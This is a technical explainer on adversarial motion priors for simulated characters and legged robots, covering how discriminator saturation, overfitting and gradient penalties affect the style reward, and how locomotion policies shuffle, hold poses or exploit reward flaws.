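# Discriminator overfitting and gradient penalties in adversarial motion priors

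## How an adversarial motion prior turns recorded motion into a reward

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) is a learned reward for training simulated characters and legged robots to move like recorded people or animals. A neural network called the discriminator learns to tell short pieces of recorded motion from short pieces of the character's own. Motion that the discriminator classes as recorded earns a high reward. A second network, the policy, controls the character and learns to move in ways that earn more reward. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for computer animation. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a real four-legged robot. The reference data, the clips that the policy's motion should resemble, was 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd.

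The policy and the discriminator train against each other, and the balance between them is easily lost. If the discriminator separates recorded from simulated motion too well, its scores no longer help the policy improve. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025), a survey of the field, lists this among the main challenges of the approach. Engineers use various methods to stabilize training, including the gradient penalty, which penalizes steep changes in the discriminator's output. How much these methods can help depends on how the discriminator's score reaches the policy.

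### Training a simulated character

In physics-based control, a policy $\pi$ outputs motor commands, and a physics simulator computes how the body moves under gravity and contact with the ground. The policy therefore controls the motion only indirectly, whereas an animator can set a character's joint angles frame by frame.

At each time step $t$ the policy receives a state $s_t$. In *AMP* the state holds the position, rotation and velocities of every body part relative to the character, and the policy also receives a goal such as a target direction. The policy outputs a bell curve over actions, and the training program draws one action $a_t$ from it at random, so training explores variations on what the policy already does. The action is a set of target angles for the joints. A proportional-derivative controller at each joint turns these targets into forces by pushing the joint toward its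 target and damping the movement. The humanoid has 34 degrees of freedom. Its policy acts 30 times a second while the simulator advances 1,200 times a second, so each action lasts 40 simulation steps.

After each step the program computes a reward $r_t$, a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later ones discounted:

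$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Peng and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 when the character had a task to perform and to 0.95 when it only had to imitate one clip. A reward 100 steps (3.3 seconds) ahead keeps 37 percent of its value at 0.99 but less than 1 percent at 0.95.

To raise the return, AMP uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, built on the standard policy-gradient estimate, an average over the $N$ steps of a batch:

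$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the action $a_t$ more probable in the state $s_t$. The factor in front of it, the advantage $A_t$, sets how far to go in that direction and with which sign. It measures how much better things went after the action than the program had reason to expect. The expectation comes from a third network, the value function $V(s)$, which learns to predict the return from a given state. The surprise at one step is

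$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage adds up the surprises from step $t$ onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step ($\lambda$ is 0.95 in *AMP*). Actions that beat the expectation become more likely, and actions that fall short of it become less likely.

A policy gradient depends on differences between rewards, so the size of a single reward matters less than how it compares with the others. Suppose every transition earned the same reward $c$ and episodes never ended early. The value function would settle at $c/(1-\gamma)$, and then $\delta_t = c + \gamma c/(1-\gamma) - c/(1-\gamma) = 0$ at every step. The policy would have nothing to learn from, whether $c$ was high or low.

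PPO's contribution is to discourage large changes to the policy in a single update. It compares the probability of each sampled action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and removes any gain from moving that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with a band of plus or minus 0.2, and −0.39 with no limit. Peng and colleagues use a band of plus or minus 0.02, which is ten times narrower.

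### A classifier in place of a hand-written reward

A character usually learns to imitate a motion clip through a reward that increases as its pose gets closer to the clip's pose at the same moment. This requires a way to choose which clip and frame the character should match. The choice is easy with one clip, but with an unsorted collection it generally takes a motion planner or a lot of manual labelling.

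Adversarial imitation avoids the matching by scoring a piece of motion only on whether it looks as if it came from the collection. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained a generator of samples together with a discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the generator with a policy. Their method, GAIL, addresses problems with two older methods. Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning, and small errors compound as the policy drifts into states that the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning first recovers a reward that explains the expert's behaviour, which often requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each update of the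 reward. GAIL instead alternates short updates to the discriminator and the policy.

Write $d^{\mathcal{M}}$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the demonstrations and $d^{\pi}$ for the distribution that the policy produces. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 and minimizes the ordinary classification loss

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d^{\mathcal{M}}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

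while the policy maximizes its return under the reward

$$r_t = -\log\left(1 - D(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

A pair with $D = 0.01$ gets a reward of 0.01, one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.69, and one with $D = 0.99$ gets 4.6. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so their $D$ is high for the policy's pairs and $\log D$ is a cost to minimize. Swapping the labels gives the same reward.

What this reward measures becomes clearer if one works out the best possible classifier. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, do so with Bayes' rule. In the labelling used here their result reads $D^* = d^{\mathcal{M}}/(d^{\mathcal{M}} + d^{\pi})$, and putting it into the reward gives

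$$r = \log\left(1 + \frac{d^{\mathcal{M}}(s,a)}{d^{\pi}(s,a)}\right)$$

The reward is high for movements that are more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's own behaviour. As the policy takes up a movement, $d^{\pi}$ rises there and the reward for that movement falls. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) identifies this non-stationarity as the difference between GAIL and traditional inverse reinforcement learning. If the two distributions coincided, $D$ would be one half everywhere and every pair would receive a reward of $\log 2$. Ho and Ermon show that the policy moves towards this point by reducing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

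All of this assumes a perfect classifier and unlimited data. Ho and Ermon point out that, with finite data, exact matching would prevent the policy from visiting any state-action pair that happens to be missing from the demonstrations.

On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 percent of expert performance. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulation, about as much as training the experts from the true reward had taken. But the conditions were favourable, because the experts were policies trained in the same simulator on the same bodies, and their actions had been recorded.

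### Motion capture records no actions

Motion capture gives the positions of an actor's body over time, but it does not record actions, such as muscle forces or target angles for a simulated character's joint controllers. A discriminator that takes state-action pairs therefore cannot be trained on the recordings alone.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) replaces the pair $(s,a)$ with the transition $(s,s')$, a state and the one after it. Torabi and colleagues argue that an imitator needs to have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, but need not take the same actions. Several policies may produce identical transitions, and any of them will do. Single states are not enough, they argue, because a distribution over states does not determine the demonstrator's behaviour and may fail on cyclic tasks. For instance, a walk played backwards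 contains exactly the same poses as the original.

Peng and colleagues adopt this change. They note that an actor's body differs from the character's, so the character may be physically unable to reproduce some recorded transitions. They found that the discriminator still worked as an objective. But because of this mismatch, a good enough classifier can keep finding a difference however good the policy is, and the equilibrium where $D$ is one half everywhere may be unreachable.

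The discriminator in *AMP* does not take the full state as input. It receives the following features for each of the two frames:

- the linear and angular velocity of the root (the pelvis), in the character's own coordinate frame;
- the local rotation of each joint;
- the local velocity of each joint;
- the three-dimensional positions of the end-effectors, such as hands and feet, in the character's own coordinate frame.

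The list contains nothing about the task, so one set of clips can serve many tasks without labels. It is also short, which helps because high-dimensional input can make the discriminator harder to train well. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, whose discriminator judged video and language, observes that such input allows many undesirable boundaries between the two classes. Leaving out too much can also cause problems. A network could in principle infer joint velocities from two consecutive poses, but when Peng and colleagues removed the velocity features, a character that was supposed to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead.

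### One iteration of the algorithm

Training repeats one cycle tens of thousands of times. In the order of the published algorithm:

1. The current policy controls the character for a batch of 4,096 steps, a little over two minutes of simulated motion. Episodes start from states that the program samples at random from the reference clips. On most tasks an episode ends as soon as any part of the body other than the feet touches the ground.
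2. For each transition in the batch, the program extracts the features of both frames, runs the discriminator on them once, and converts its output into a style reward between 0 and 1. (*AMP* replaces GAIL's logarithmic loss with a least-squares one, and the reward formula changes with it.)
3. The program mixes the style reward with the task reward, which might measure how closely the character keeps to a target speed: $r_t = w^G r^G_t + w^S r^S_t$. Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for all tasks.
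4. The trajectories go into a replay buffer, a store of recent and older policy motion. The discriminator then takes several training steps, each on 256 transitions from the reference data and 256 from the buffer, with a gradient penalty in its loss.
5. The program computes advantages from the mixed rewards and updates the value function and the policy, using only the trajectories from this iteration.

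The rewards in step 5 come from the discriminator as it was before step 4, so the policy always learns from scores that are one update old. GAIL instead updates the discriminator before computing the policy's costs. The lag has little effect while the discriminator changes slowly. Neither network ever trains to completion against a fixed version of the other.

Training a policy in *AMP* took 100 to 300 million samples, or 24,000 to 73,000 such cycles, and 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores. Escontrela and colleagues ran 5,280 simulated robots in parallel, collected 126,720 transitions per cycle, and finished 4 billion steps in 16 hours on one graphics card. They also weighted style more heavily, at 0.65 against 0.35 for the task.

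Because the two rewards are added, a policy can make up for poor style with good task performance. At equal weights, a style reward of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9 give the same total as 0.5 and 0.6. If the style reward stops varying, only the task reward changes the total. For comparison, Escontrela and colleagues trained policies on the task reward alone. The robot learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed with large torques, which they judged too violent to try on hardware.

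### The policy receives a number and no gradient

AMP's vocabulary and much of its engineering come from image-generating GANs, but the two are quite different in one respect that matters for every remedy carried over from one to the other.

In an image GAN the generator $G_\theta$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $x = G_\theta(z)$, and the image goes straight into the discriminator. Both are differentiable functions, so the chain rule runs through them without a break:

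$$\nabla_\theta D(G_\theta(z)) = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta}$$

The slope of the discriminator at this image, $\partial D/\partial x$, has one entry for every pixel. Each entry gives the direction in which to change that pixel, and training adjusts the generator's weights accordingly.

In adversarial imitation, a physics simulator sits between the policy and the discriminator. According to *ADAIL* (2020), differentiating through an environment step is often intractable, which is why GAIL uses reinforcement learning. *Dyna-AIL* (2019) notes that the policy update ignores the gradient with respect to the state because states come from the environment. Baram and colleagues add that in GAIL, the gradient with respect to the action stops where the action is randomly sampled. AMP has no action gradient at all because its discriminator doesn't take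 actions as input, so the policy affects the score only through the simulator.

The style reward is a single number per step. Suppose that at two nearly identical moments of a stride, the policy samples a slightly larger knee angle and a slightly smaller one, and the transitions earn style rewards of 0.58 and 0.62 respectively. All else being equal, PPO will make the smaller angle more likely. The reward doesn't show whether the knee, the foot or the speed of the pelvis made the difference, so each one's effect has to be estimated from many more samples, which is a noisy process.

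The discriminator's slope still matters, but only indirectly. A steep discriminator may give very different rewards to nearly identical transitions, while a flat one gives them all the same reward. Learning depends on how much the reward varies among the transitions the policy produces, and on whether it varies in a useful direction. A useful slope at a point the policy never visits does not help it learn.

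Baram and colleagues restored the gradient by training an additional network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then passing the discriminator's gradient back through this learned model of the environment. On a simulated one-legged hopper, with four expert trajectories, their method reached a total reward of 3,670 against 3,614 for GAIL, so there was little left to gain on that task. They concede that the approach adds a second network that must stay accurate as the policy changes, whereas AMP does not use such a network.

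The stabilizers therefore all act on the discriminator's side of the simulator. Least-squares losses and Wasserstein critics (discriminators with an unbounded score) change the loss, and gradient penalties limit the discriminator's slope. Clipping changes how the discriminator's output becomes the style reward, and replay buffers change the data it trains on.

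## How an overconfident discriminator stops informing the policy

A style reward can guide the policy only if better motion earns a higher reward than worse motion. An overconfident discriminator gives nearly all policy motion the lowest score, so a stumble earns about the same reward as an almost natural step. Li and colleagues call this discriminator saturation. They expect it mainly early in training, when the policy's motion is still far from the reference data. They consider it especially harmful in difficult settings such as rough terrain, where good behaviour is hard to find by trial and error.

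Saturation is easy to confuse with overfitting to a small set of clips, or with arbitrary scores for motion that appears in neither the recordings nor the policy's output. Each of these faults can ruin the reward, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Saturation, overfitting and unfamiliar motion

Saturation usually reflects a real difference between recorded and simulated motion. Suppose the feet sink slightly into the floor in every recording, which the simulator does not allow. A discriminator that relies on this cue will classify every clip correctly, including clips outside its training data. The policy cannot learn from the cue because it cannot reproduce it, and adding more recordings with the same flaw would not help.

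An overfitted discriminator relies on accidental details of the training clips, and AMP's datasets are often small enough to allow this. The clips that Peng and colleagues imitated one at a time last between 0.45 seconds (a dog's canter) and 2.93 seconds (a crawl). At 30 steps a second, the canter contains about 13 transitions. A discriminator with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, the size of their policy network, has more than half a million weights. It could memorize the 13 transitions and reject everything else, including another good stride by the same dog. More varied recordings help, and the largest dataset in *AMP* has 434 seconds of motion from eight actors.

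Testing the discriminator on recordings held back from training can distinguish the two faults. If it scores these recordings as highly as the training clips but rejects the policy's motion, it has found a real difference. If it also rejects the held-back recordings, it has overfitted. The policy's rewards cannot distinguish the faults, because they are close to the minimum in both cases.

Training does not determine the discriminator's score for unfamiliar motion, because the loss contains only reference motion and policy motion. Anywhere else, the formula for the ideal classifier, $d^{\mathcal{M}}/(d^{\mathcal{M}} + d^{\pi})$, gives zero divided by zero. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* that the discriminator learns to separate the reference data from the policy's motion, not from everything else. Each policy update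 is likely to produce some motion outside both sets, and the reward for that motion depends on how the network extrapolates. The policy is discouraged from exploring the motion if the score is too low, and may exploit the error if it is too high. The reward may vary a lot, but the variation is a poor guide to the motion's quality. PPO's limit on policy changes should reduce the damage, since it keeps new motion fairly close to motion that the discriminator has already trained on.

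### Why separation is often easy

Some differences between recorded and simulated motion are permanent. A common source is retargeting, which transfers an actor's movement to a body with different proportions. *AMP*'s successors on humanoid robots depend on it. For example, *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) fits three human clips to the Unitree G1 robot by inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the limbs in the desired places. This calculation is geometric, so on its own it does not ensure that the robot's motors could produce the movement at the robot's weight.

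In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017), a humanoid with 56 joint angles learned from recordings of arbitrary people. After very limited preprocessing, the retargeted motion visibly broke the laws of physics, with bodies that floated or penetrated other objects. No policy in a correct simulator can match such frames exactly.

Policies also add flaws of their own that the discriminator can detect. In experiments by Diwan and colleagues, finished AMP policies walked at 1.87 metres per second on average, against 1.31 in the recordings. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 736 m/s³ at the pelvis, against 130 in the recordings. These runs had no exploration noise, which would presumably add more jitter during training. Unlike a foot in the floor, excess speed and jerk are flaws the policy could correct. But they still make classification easy,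 and an overconfident discriminator gives no extra reward for a partial correction.

Longer input windows make it even easier for the discriminator to tell policy motion from reference motion. Li and colleagues put the usual length at two to eight frames. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses sequences of five steps, and *ADP* (2026), a variant of AMP for humanoid walking, also replaces single transitions with windows. A longer window shows more of a movement's timing, but it also gives the discriminator more evidence. Suppose each frame is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference data. For one frame, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.25, and the reward is $\log(1 + 1/3) = 0.29$. If five such frames were independent, the odds that they came from the policy would be 243 to 1, and the reward would drop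 to 0.004. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the real drop is smaller.

### The perfect-discriminator theorems

In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) asked why image generators train worse as the discriminator improves. Their answer depends on the support of each distribution, which is the set of samples to which it gives any probability. A perfect discriminator outputs 1 everywhere on the support of the real data and 0 everywhere on the support of the generated data.

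Their first theorem covers supports that lie in two disjoint compact sets. Because these sets are closed and bounded, a gap of some minimum width separates them. A smooth, perfect discriminator then exists whose gradient is zero at every point of both sets. The proof widens each set by a third of the gap, assigns 1 to one widened set and 0 to the other, and interpolates smoothly between them. The discriminator therefore slopes only in the gap, where there are no samples.

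The second theorem allows the supports to meet, under these conditions:

- each support lies in a closed manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent) with fewer dimensions than the space around it;
- the manifolds do not "perfectly align", which means that wherever they meet, the directions along one and the directions along the other together span the whole space;
- each distribution is continuous within its own manifold, so that a subset of zero size has zero probability.

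As a simple example, suppose two distributions lie on curves in a plane that cross at a single point. That point has zero probability, so misclassifying it doesn't affect the discriminator's accuracy. A perfect discriminator therefore exists, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere on both curves.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL's policy is supposed to reduce, is therefore stuck at its maximum of $\log 2$. Arjovsky and Bottou stress that this holds no matter how close together the manifolds are. The ideal GAIL reward, $\log(1 + d^{\mathcal{M}}/d^{\pi})$, has the same problem. It is $\log 1 = 0$ wherever the reference data has no probability, so a policy sample just outside the reference data gets the same reward as one far from it.

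This seems to contradict the convergence proof of Goodfellow and colleagues, which requires the discriminator to reach its optimum at every step. Their proof, however, adjusts the generated distribution directly, so it can add probability wherever it is missing. A real network can change that distribution only by changing its weights a little at a time. If small changes to the weights leave the divergence at $\log 2$, its gradient is zero and gives no direction for improvement.

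Whether motion data meets the conditions of the theorems is less obvious. Diwan and colleagues argue that it does, because the policy is a neural network that maps a few features into the discriminator's larger input space. This argument ignores the random noise in the actions and the simulator between the policy and the discriminator. A better reason is that an action has roughly one number for each joint axis, whereas the next state has a position and a velocity for each, plus the movement of the pelvis. From a given state, the character can therefore reach only a lower-dimensional subset of the conceivable next states, and a retargeted recording may lie outside it. Strictly, the second theorem does not cover two sets that intersect and obey a common constraint. The policy's transitions and the recorded ones may be such sets, because in both the positions of the hands and feet follow from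 the joint angles. But this hardly affects the conclusion for the training data, because a clip traces a single curve through the space of features and the policy's noisy transitions will almost never land exactly on it.

The theorems prove only that a perfect discriminator exists. A network trained for a few steps between policy updates may be far from perfect.

### Constant rewards, not vanishing gradients

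For image generators trained with the loss $\log(1-D)$, Arjovsky and Bottou show that the gradient used to train the generator shrinks toward zero as the discriminator approaches the perfect one. If the discriminator differs from the perfect one by less than $\epsilon$, counting errors in both its output and its slope, that gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights.

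In AMP, the discriminator's gradient never reaches the policy, so an overconfident discriminator has to harm the policy through the reward. Much of the motion imitation literature still repeats the vanishing-gradient explanation. Li and colleagues write of near-zero gradients, and Peng and colleagues chose a least-squares loss because gradients vanish as a sigmoid saturates.

If $D$ is below $\epsilon$ on all policy motion, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ lies between 0 and about $\epsilon$, so the rewards of any two transitions differ by at most about $\epsilon$. In the limit, every transition gets the same reward and the expected policy gradient is zero, because action probabilities sum to 1 and no update can make every action more likely. The gradient estimated from a finite batch will not be exactly zero, but it will be only noise.

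A discriminator can be flat almost everywhere without giving a constant reward, although the two usually occur together. For example, its output could rise in steps, from 0.1 for a stumble to 0.2 for a limp and 0.3 for a stiff walk. An image generator would learn nothing from this discriminator because the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but PPO could learn from it quite well, as long as the policy's random variations sometimes cross from one level to the next.

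The argument about constant rewards also holds only if episodes have a fixed length. Most AMP tasks end the episode when the character falls. If the constant is positive, falling forfeits future reward, so the policy still has a reason to stay upright in whatever way is easiest. If the constant is negative, ending the episode early stops the losses. *Push the Limit* (2026), a paper on training a full-size humanoid robot to sprint, reports that the policy learned to end episodes early when style rewards were negative. The remedy was to shift the reward so that its lowest value was zero.

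### A worked example

Let a single number $x$ stand for the quality of a transition, with reference motion at positive values. The policy has produced two transitions, at $x = -1$ and $x = -2$, and the first is the better one. The discriminator is

$$D(x) = \text{sigmoid}(kx) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-kx}}$$

where $k$ sets how sharply it separates the two sides. If all reference motion lies above zero and all policy motion below, every increase in $k$ lowers the cross-entropy loss. Without some form of restraint, training therefore keeps pushing $k$ up.

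| Reward map | $k$ | Reward at $x=-1$ | Reward at $x=-2$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| $\log D$ | 1 | −1.31 | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| $\log D$ | 10 | −10.0 | −20.0 | 10.0 |

With GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, the better transition still gets a higher reward at $k = 10$, but the difference has shrunk by a factor of about 4,000. With $\log D$, the difference grows. The discriminator is the same in both cases, so whether the reward saturates also depends on the reward map. The clipping in *AMP*'s own reward map can remove reward differences altogether. Sigmoid classifiers are also still in use. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026), for example, defines its basic AMP discriminator by a logit and a binary classification loss.

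The reward $\log D$ also has drawbacks. It is always negative, so with early termination an overconfident discriminator would make a quick fall attractive. Large differences in $\log D$ between policy transitions may also carry little information. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a policy transition's logit is proportional to $D$, which at $k = 10$ is 0.000045 at one point in the example and far less at the other. Training therefore has almost no influence on which of two such transitions gets the lower logit. The formula in the example guarantees the right order, but a real network with hundreds of inputs does not.

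Arjovsky and Bottou found a related problem in image generators that minimize $-\log D$. If the errors of a nearly perfect discriminator behave like white noise, the generator's updates have infinite variance. They concede that this assumption is too strong, but in their experiments the updates grew larger and more erratic as the discriminator trained, and image quality fell.

### Can normalization recover small differences?

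Many PPO programs normalize advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If we treat the two rewards in the example as advantages, normalization turns them into +1 and −1 at both $k = 1$ and $k = 10$. Saturation therefore looks harmless as long as the style reward is the only reward.

Normalization corrects this less completely when there are more than two samples. Far below the boundary, $-\log(1-D)$ is close to $e^{kx}$, so rewards fall off exponentially. For eleven transitions spaced evenly from $x = -1$ to $x = -2$, with $k = 10$, the best one has a normalized advantage of 2.9 and the next 0.8, while the worst seven all lie between −0.43 and −0.50. The policy therefore learns from its rare best samples and hardly distinguishes among the rest.

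Normalization also enlarges errors in the value function's predictions, which are used to compute the advantages. At $k = 10$, a prediction error of 0.001 is over 20 times the difference between the two rewards. In single precision, $1 - 0.000000002$ rounds to exactly 1, so a program that evaluates the formula literally returns a reward of zero for the worse transition and for any transition the discriminator scores lower.

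Once there is a task reward, normalization cannot help, because it divides the sum of the two rewards by one number and so keeps their proportions the same. Suppose the better-looking transition has a task reward of 0.6 and the worse-looking one 0.7, with both weights at 0.5 as in *AMP*. At $k = 1$ the totals are 0.457 and 0.413, and the policy moves toward the better-looking motion. At $k = 10$ they are 0.300 and 0.350, and it moves toward the worse-looking one. The style reward now has almost no effect, although the total reward may keep rising as task performance improves. Training on the task reward alone produced violent leg vibrations on Escontrela and colleagues' robot. *Push the Limit* gives style a weight of only 0.2, which makes small differences in the style reward matter even less. Normalizing the two rewards separately would restore the balance, but it would also amplify any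 noise in the style reward.

### Experiments on AMP's discriminator

Diwan and colleagues tested AMP's discriminator directly in three experiments on a simulated humanoid learning to walk. The tests were part of their case for their own method, NEAR, which learns a fixed reward before policy training starts. Their version of AMP differs from the original in three relevant ways. The discriminator is trained with sigmoid cross-entropy instead of least squares, the listed gradient penalty weight is 5 where Peng and colleagues used 10, and PPO's clipping range is ten times as wide.

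The first test measured how much the reward varies when the policy does not change. Diwan and colleagues trained the policy on 2, 5 or 10 million samples, stopped updating it, and kept training the discriminator. The rewards varied widely across independent runs of the same policy, and their range differed greatly between the three stopping points. The variance was lower for policies that had trained longer, which they attribute to greater overlap between the policy's motion and the reference motion.

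They take the high variance as a sign of a poor reward, but the evidence for this is weak. Motion quality differs between runs of the same policy, so a good reward would vary too. They do not report a comparison with an independent measure of motion quality, which would have settled the question. The result also does not contradict saturation, because the discriminator in this test outputs a raw logit, and logits of −10 and −20 are far apart even though a sigmoid maps both to nearly zero.

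For the second test, they added growing perturbations to the reference data and recorded the discriminator's output at several points in training. The average score fell with distance from the real data, but the standard deviation at each distance was large compared with the mean, so a single score revealed little about how far a sample was from the recordings. This result applies mostly to unfamiliar motion. Perturbing the features of a recorded pose can produce combinations that no body could have, such as a hand position that doesn't fit the arm's joint angles, and the policy will never visit those. The falling average is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a discriminator in normal training keeps some information about distance from the real data.

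The third test repeated an experiment by Arjovsky and Bottou, who had trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, frozen it, and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even when the generated images were already very good. Diwan and colleagues did the same with walking policies trained on 0.5, 2 or 5 million samples, using 74 reference clips. The retrained discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations. Its input gradient and its output on the policy's motion both fell rapidly towards zero.

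This is good evidence that a discriminator can saturate quickly when the policy stands still, but it is weaker evidence about later training. The full walking runs took 60 million samples, so even the most advanced of these policies had completed about 8 percent of its training and may still have walked badly. The test also cannot distinguish saturation from overfitting, because Diwan and colleagues do not report accuracy on recordings held back from training.

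In normal training, unlike in the test, the discriminator takes a limited number of steps before the policy changes and supplies new motion, so it may never get the 75 uninterrupted iterations it needs. Diwan and colleagues say it is "still unclear" why adversarial methods perform about as well as the alternatives despite these problems, and they offer the changing inputs as one possible reason. If they are right, more discriminator steps per policy update should make the reward less informative, but they did not vary that number.

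## How policies exploit a learned style reward

A policy still learns when its style reward is faulty, because PPO keeps increasing the return where it can. The kind of fault influences which behaviour the policy learns.

| What the policy ends up doing | Fault in the reward | Exploitation? |
|---|---|---|
| Settles into a safe motion | The style reward is flat over everything the policy has tried | No, a failure to learn |
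| Repeats one part of a clip | The discriminator scores each short window by itself, and one part scores well | Sometimes |
| Moves in a way that no recording shows | The discriminator wrongly gives that motion a high score | Yes |
| Follows the task reward alone | The style reward is silent about some or all of the motion | No, a failure to learn the style |

In the strict sense, a policy exploits the style reward when it earns reward, or avoids losing it, through motion that does not resemble the reference data. One can distinguish this from a failure to learn by checking whether a faithful imitation would have earned more. If it would have, the reward ranks the two motions correctly and training did not find the better one. Otherwise, the reward is wrong, and training the policy further will not help.

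### Shuffling instead of flipping

*AMP* describes a policy that learned a safe behaviour instead of the skill it was trained to imitate. Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to imitate a 1.65-second clip of a front flip, with the style reward as its only reward. The character learned to shuffle forwards without falling, and never flipped. Its pose error was 0.425 metres, the largest among the 20 motions they tested. Pose error is the average distance between the character's joints and the same joints in the recording, measured relative to the pelvis after the two motions are aligned in time. Motion tracking, which rewards closeness to the clip's pose at each moment, had an error of 0.278 metres on the flip. This was also its largest error across the motions, so the flip was hard for both methods.

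Policies probably learn to shuffle rather than flip because a fall ends the episode and cuts off later reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a character that earns a steady reward of $c$ per step has a return of almost $20c$. If it attempts a flip and the episode ends in a fall after half a second, it collects about $10.7c$ at the same rate. The failed flip would need nearly twice the reward per step from the discriminator to match shuffling, and a flat reward rules that out. Peng and colleagues started episodes from random frames of the clip, some of them presumably in mid-air, but the policy still shuffled.

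Tracking methods can end an episode when the character's pose strays too far from the clip, so a policy gains nothing by shuffling. AMP cannot use this rule because it has no target frame to compare the pose with.

A completed flip would probably have earned more than a shuffle, so the shuffle is a failure to learn rather than an exploit, although the distinction is less clear when the character is rewarded for staying alive. *AMP* doesn't report the style reward for either motion, so this diagnosis is partly a guess. The discriminator may have scored the two motions about the same, or it may have scored the flip higher while every half-finished attempt ended in a fall.

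### Holding a pose instead of rolling

The character that held a fixed pose when its discriminator had no velocity features failed for a different reason. Because rolling requires ground contact, Peng and colleagues had turned off the rule that ends an episode when the character touches the ground, so it could lie still without ending the episode.

A held pose can closely match a frame of the clip, so the discriminator can distinguish it only by its lack of movement. Two consecutive poses show very little movement. At 30 frames per second, a joint turning at 3 radians per second moves 0.1 radians between frames. Rolling and lying still therefore differ by 3 radians per second in a velocity feature, but by only 0.1 radians in the change between poses. A network could learn to amplify the smaller difference, but a gradient penalty discourages such steep responses, which may be why the two poses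 were not enough. With velocity features, the pose error for the roll was 0.088 metres, close to the 0.072 metres of motion tracking.

If the discriminator scored the held pose about as highly as a real roll, the policy was exploiting the style reward. Holding a pose is the extreme case of repeating part of a clip, because the repeated part is a single frame. *AMP*'s discriminator takes only two frames at a time as input, so it cannot distinguish the first repetition from the hundredth.

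Policies trained on large collections of clips can also repeat the same motion, a problem usually called mode collapse. In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained a low-level controller on 187 clips. The controller receives a list of numbers that selects a skill, and two extra terms in its training objective encourage different lists to produce different motions. Without those terms, a large share of about 1,000 test trajectories matched one clip of a person standing idle. The discriminator correctly accepted this motion because it was in the recordings, so the policy failed to cover the data but did not exploit a discriminator error.

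*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that even with an ideal discriminator, which rewards only the expert's actions, an agent may keep looping to collect more reward instead of finishing its task.

### When the style reward is silent

An overconfident discriminator leaves the policy with only the task reward to follow. This can also happen for part of a movement when the discriminator works normally. In *AMP*, Peng and colleagues trained a character to walk in a given direction while raising a hand to a given height. With only waving clips as reference data, the character reached 0.949 of the maximum return for waving and 0.683 for direction, and it moved with a clumsy shuffling gait. The clips contained no walking, so the style reward did little to favor a graceful gait over a clumsy one. With walking clips added, the returns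 were 0.891 for waving and 0.885 for direction.

Leaving joints out of the discriminator's input can create similar gaps. *PMP* (2023), which builds motion priors for separate parts of the body, points out that these joints follow the task reward alone and get no guidance toward natural motion.

Both cases may well be exploitation of the task reward, but neither exploits the style reward, because the policy gains no style reward from moving badly. In *ASE*, policies that learned each task from scratch had a return of 0.67 for reaching a target location, against 0.45 for policies that used the pretrained controller. The policies trained from scratch often used energetic, erratic movements that propelled the character toward the target faster.

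### How continued training corrects an exploit

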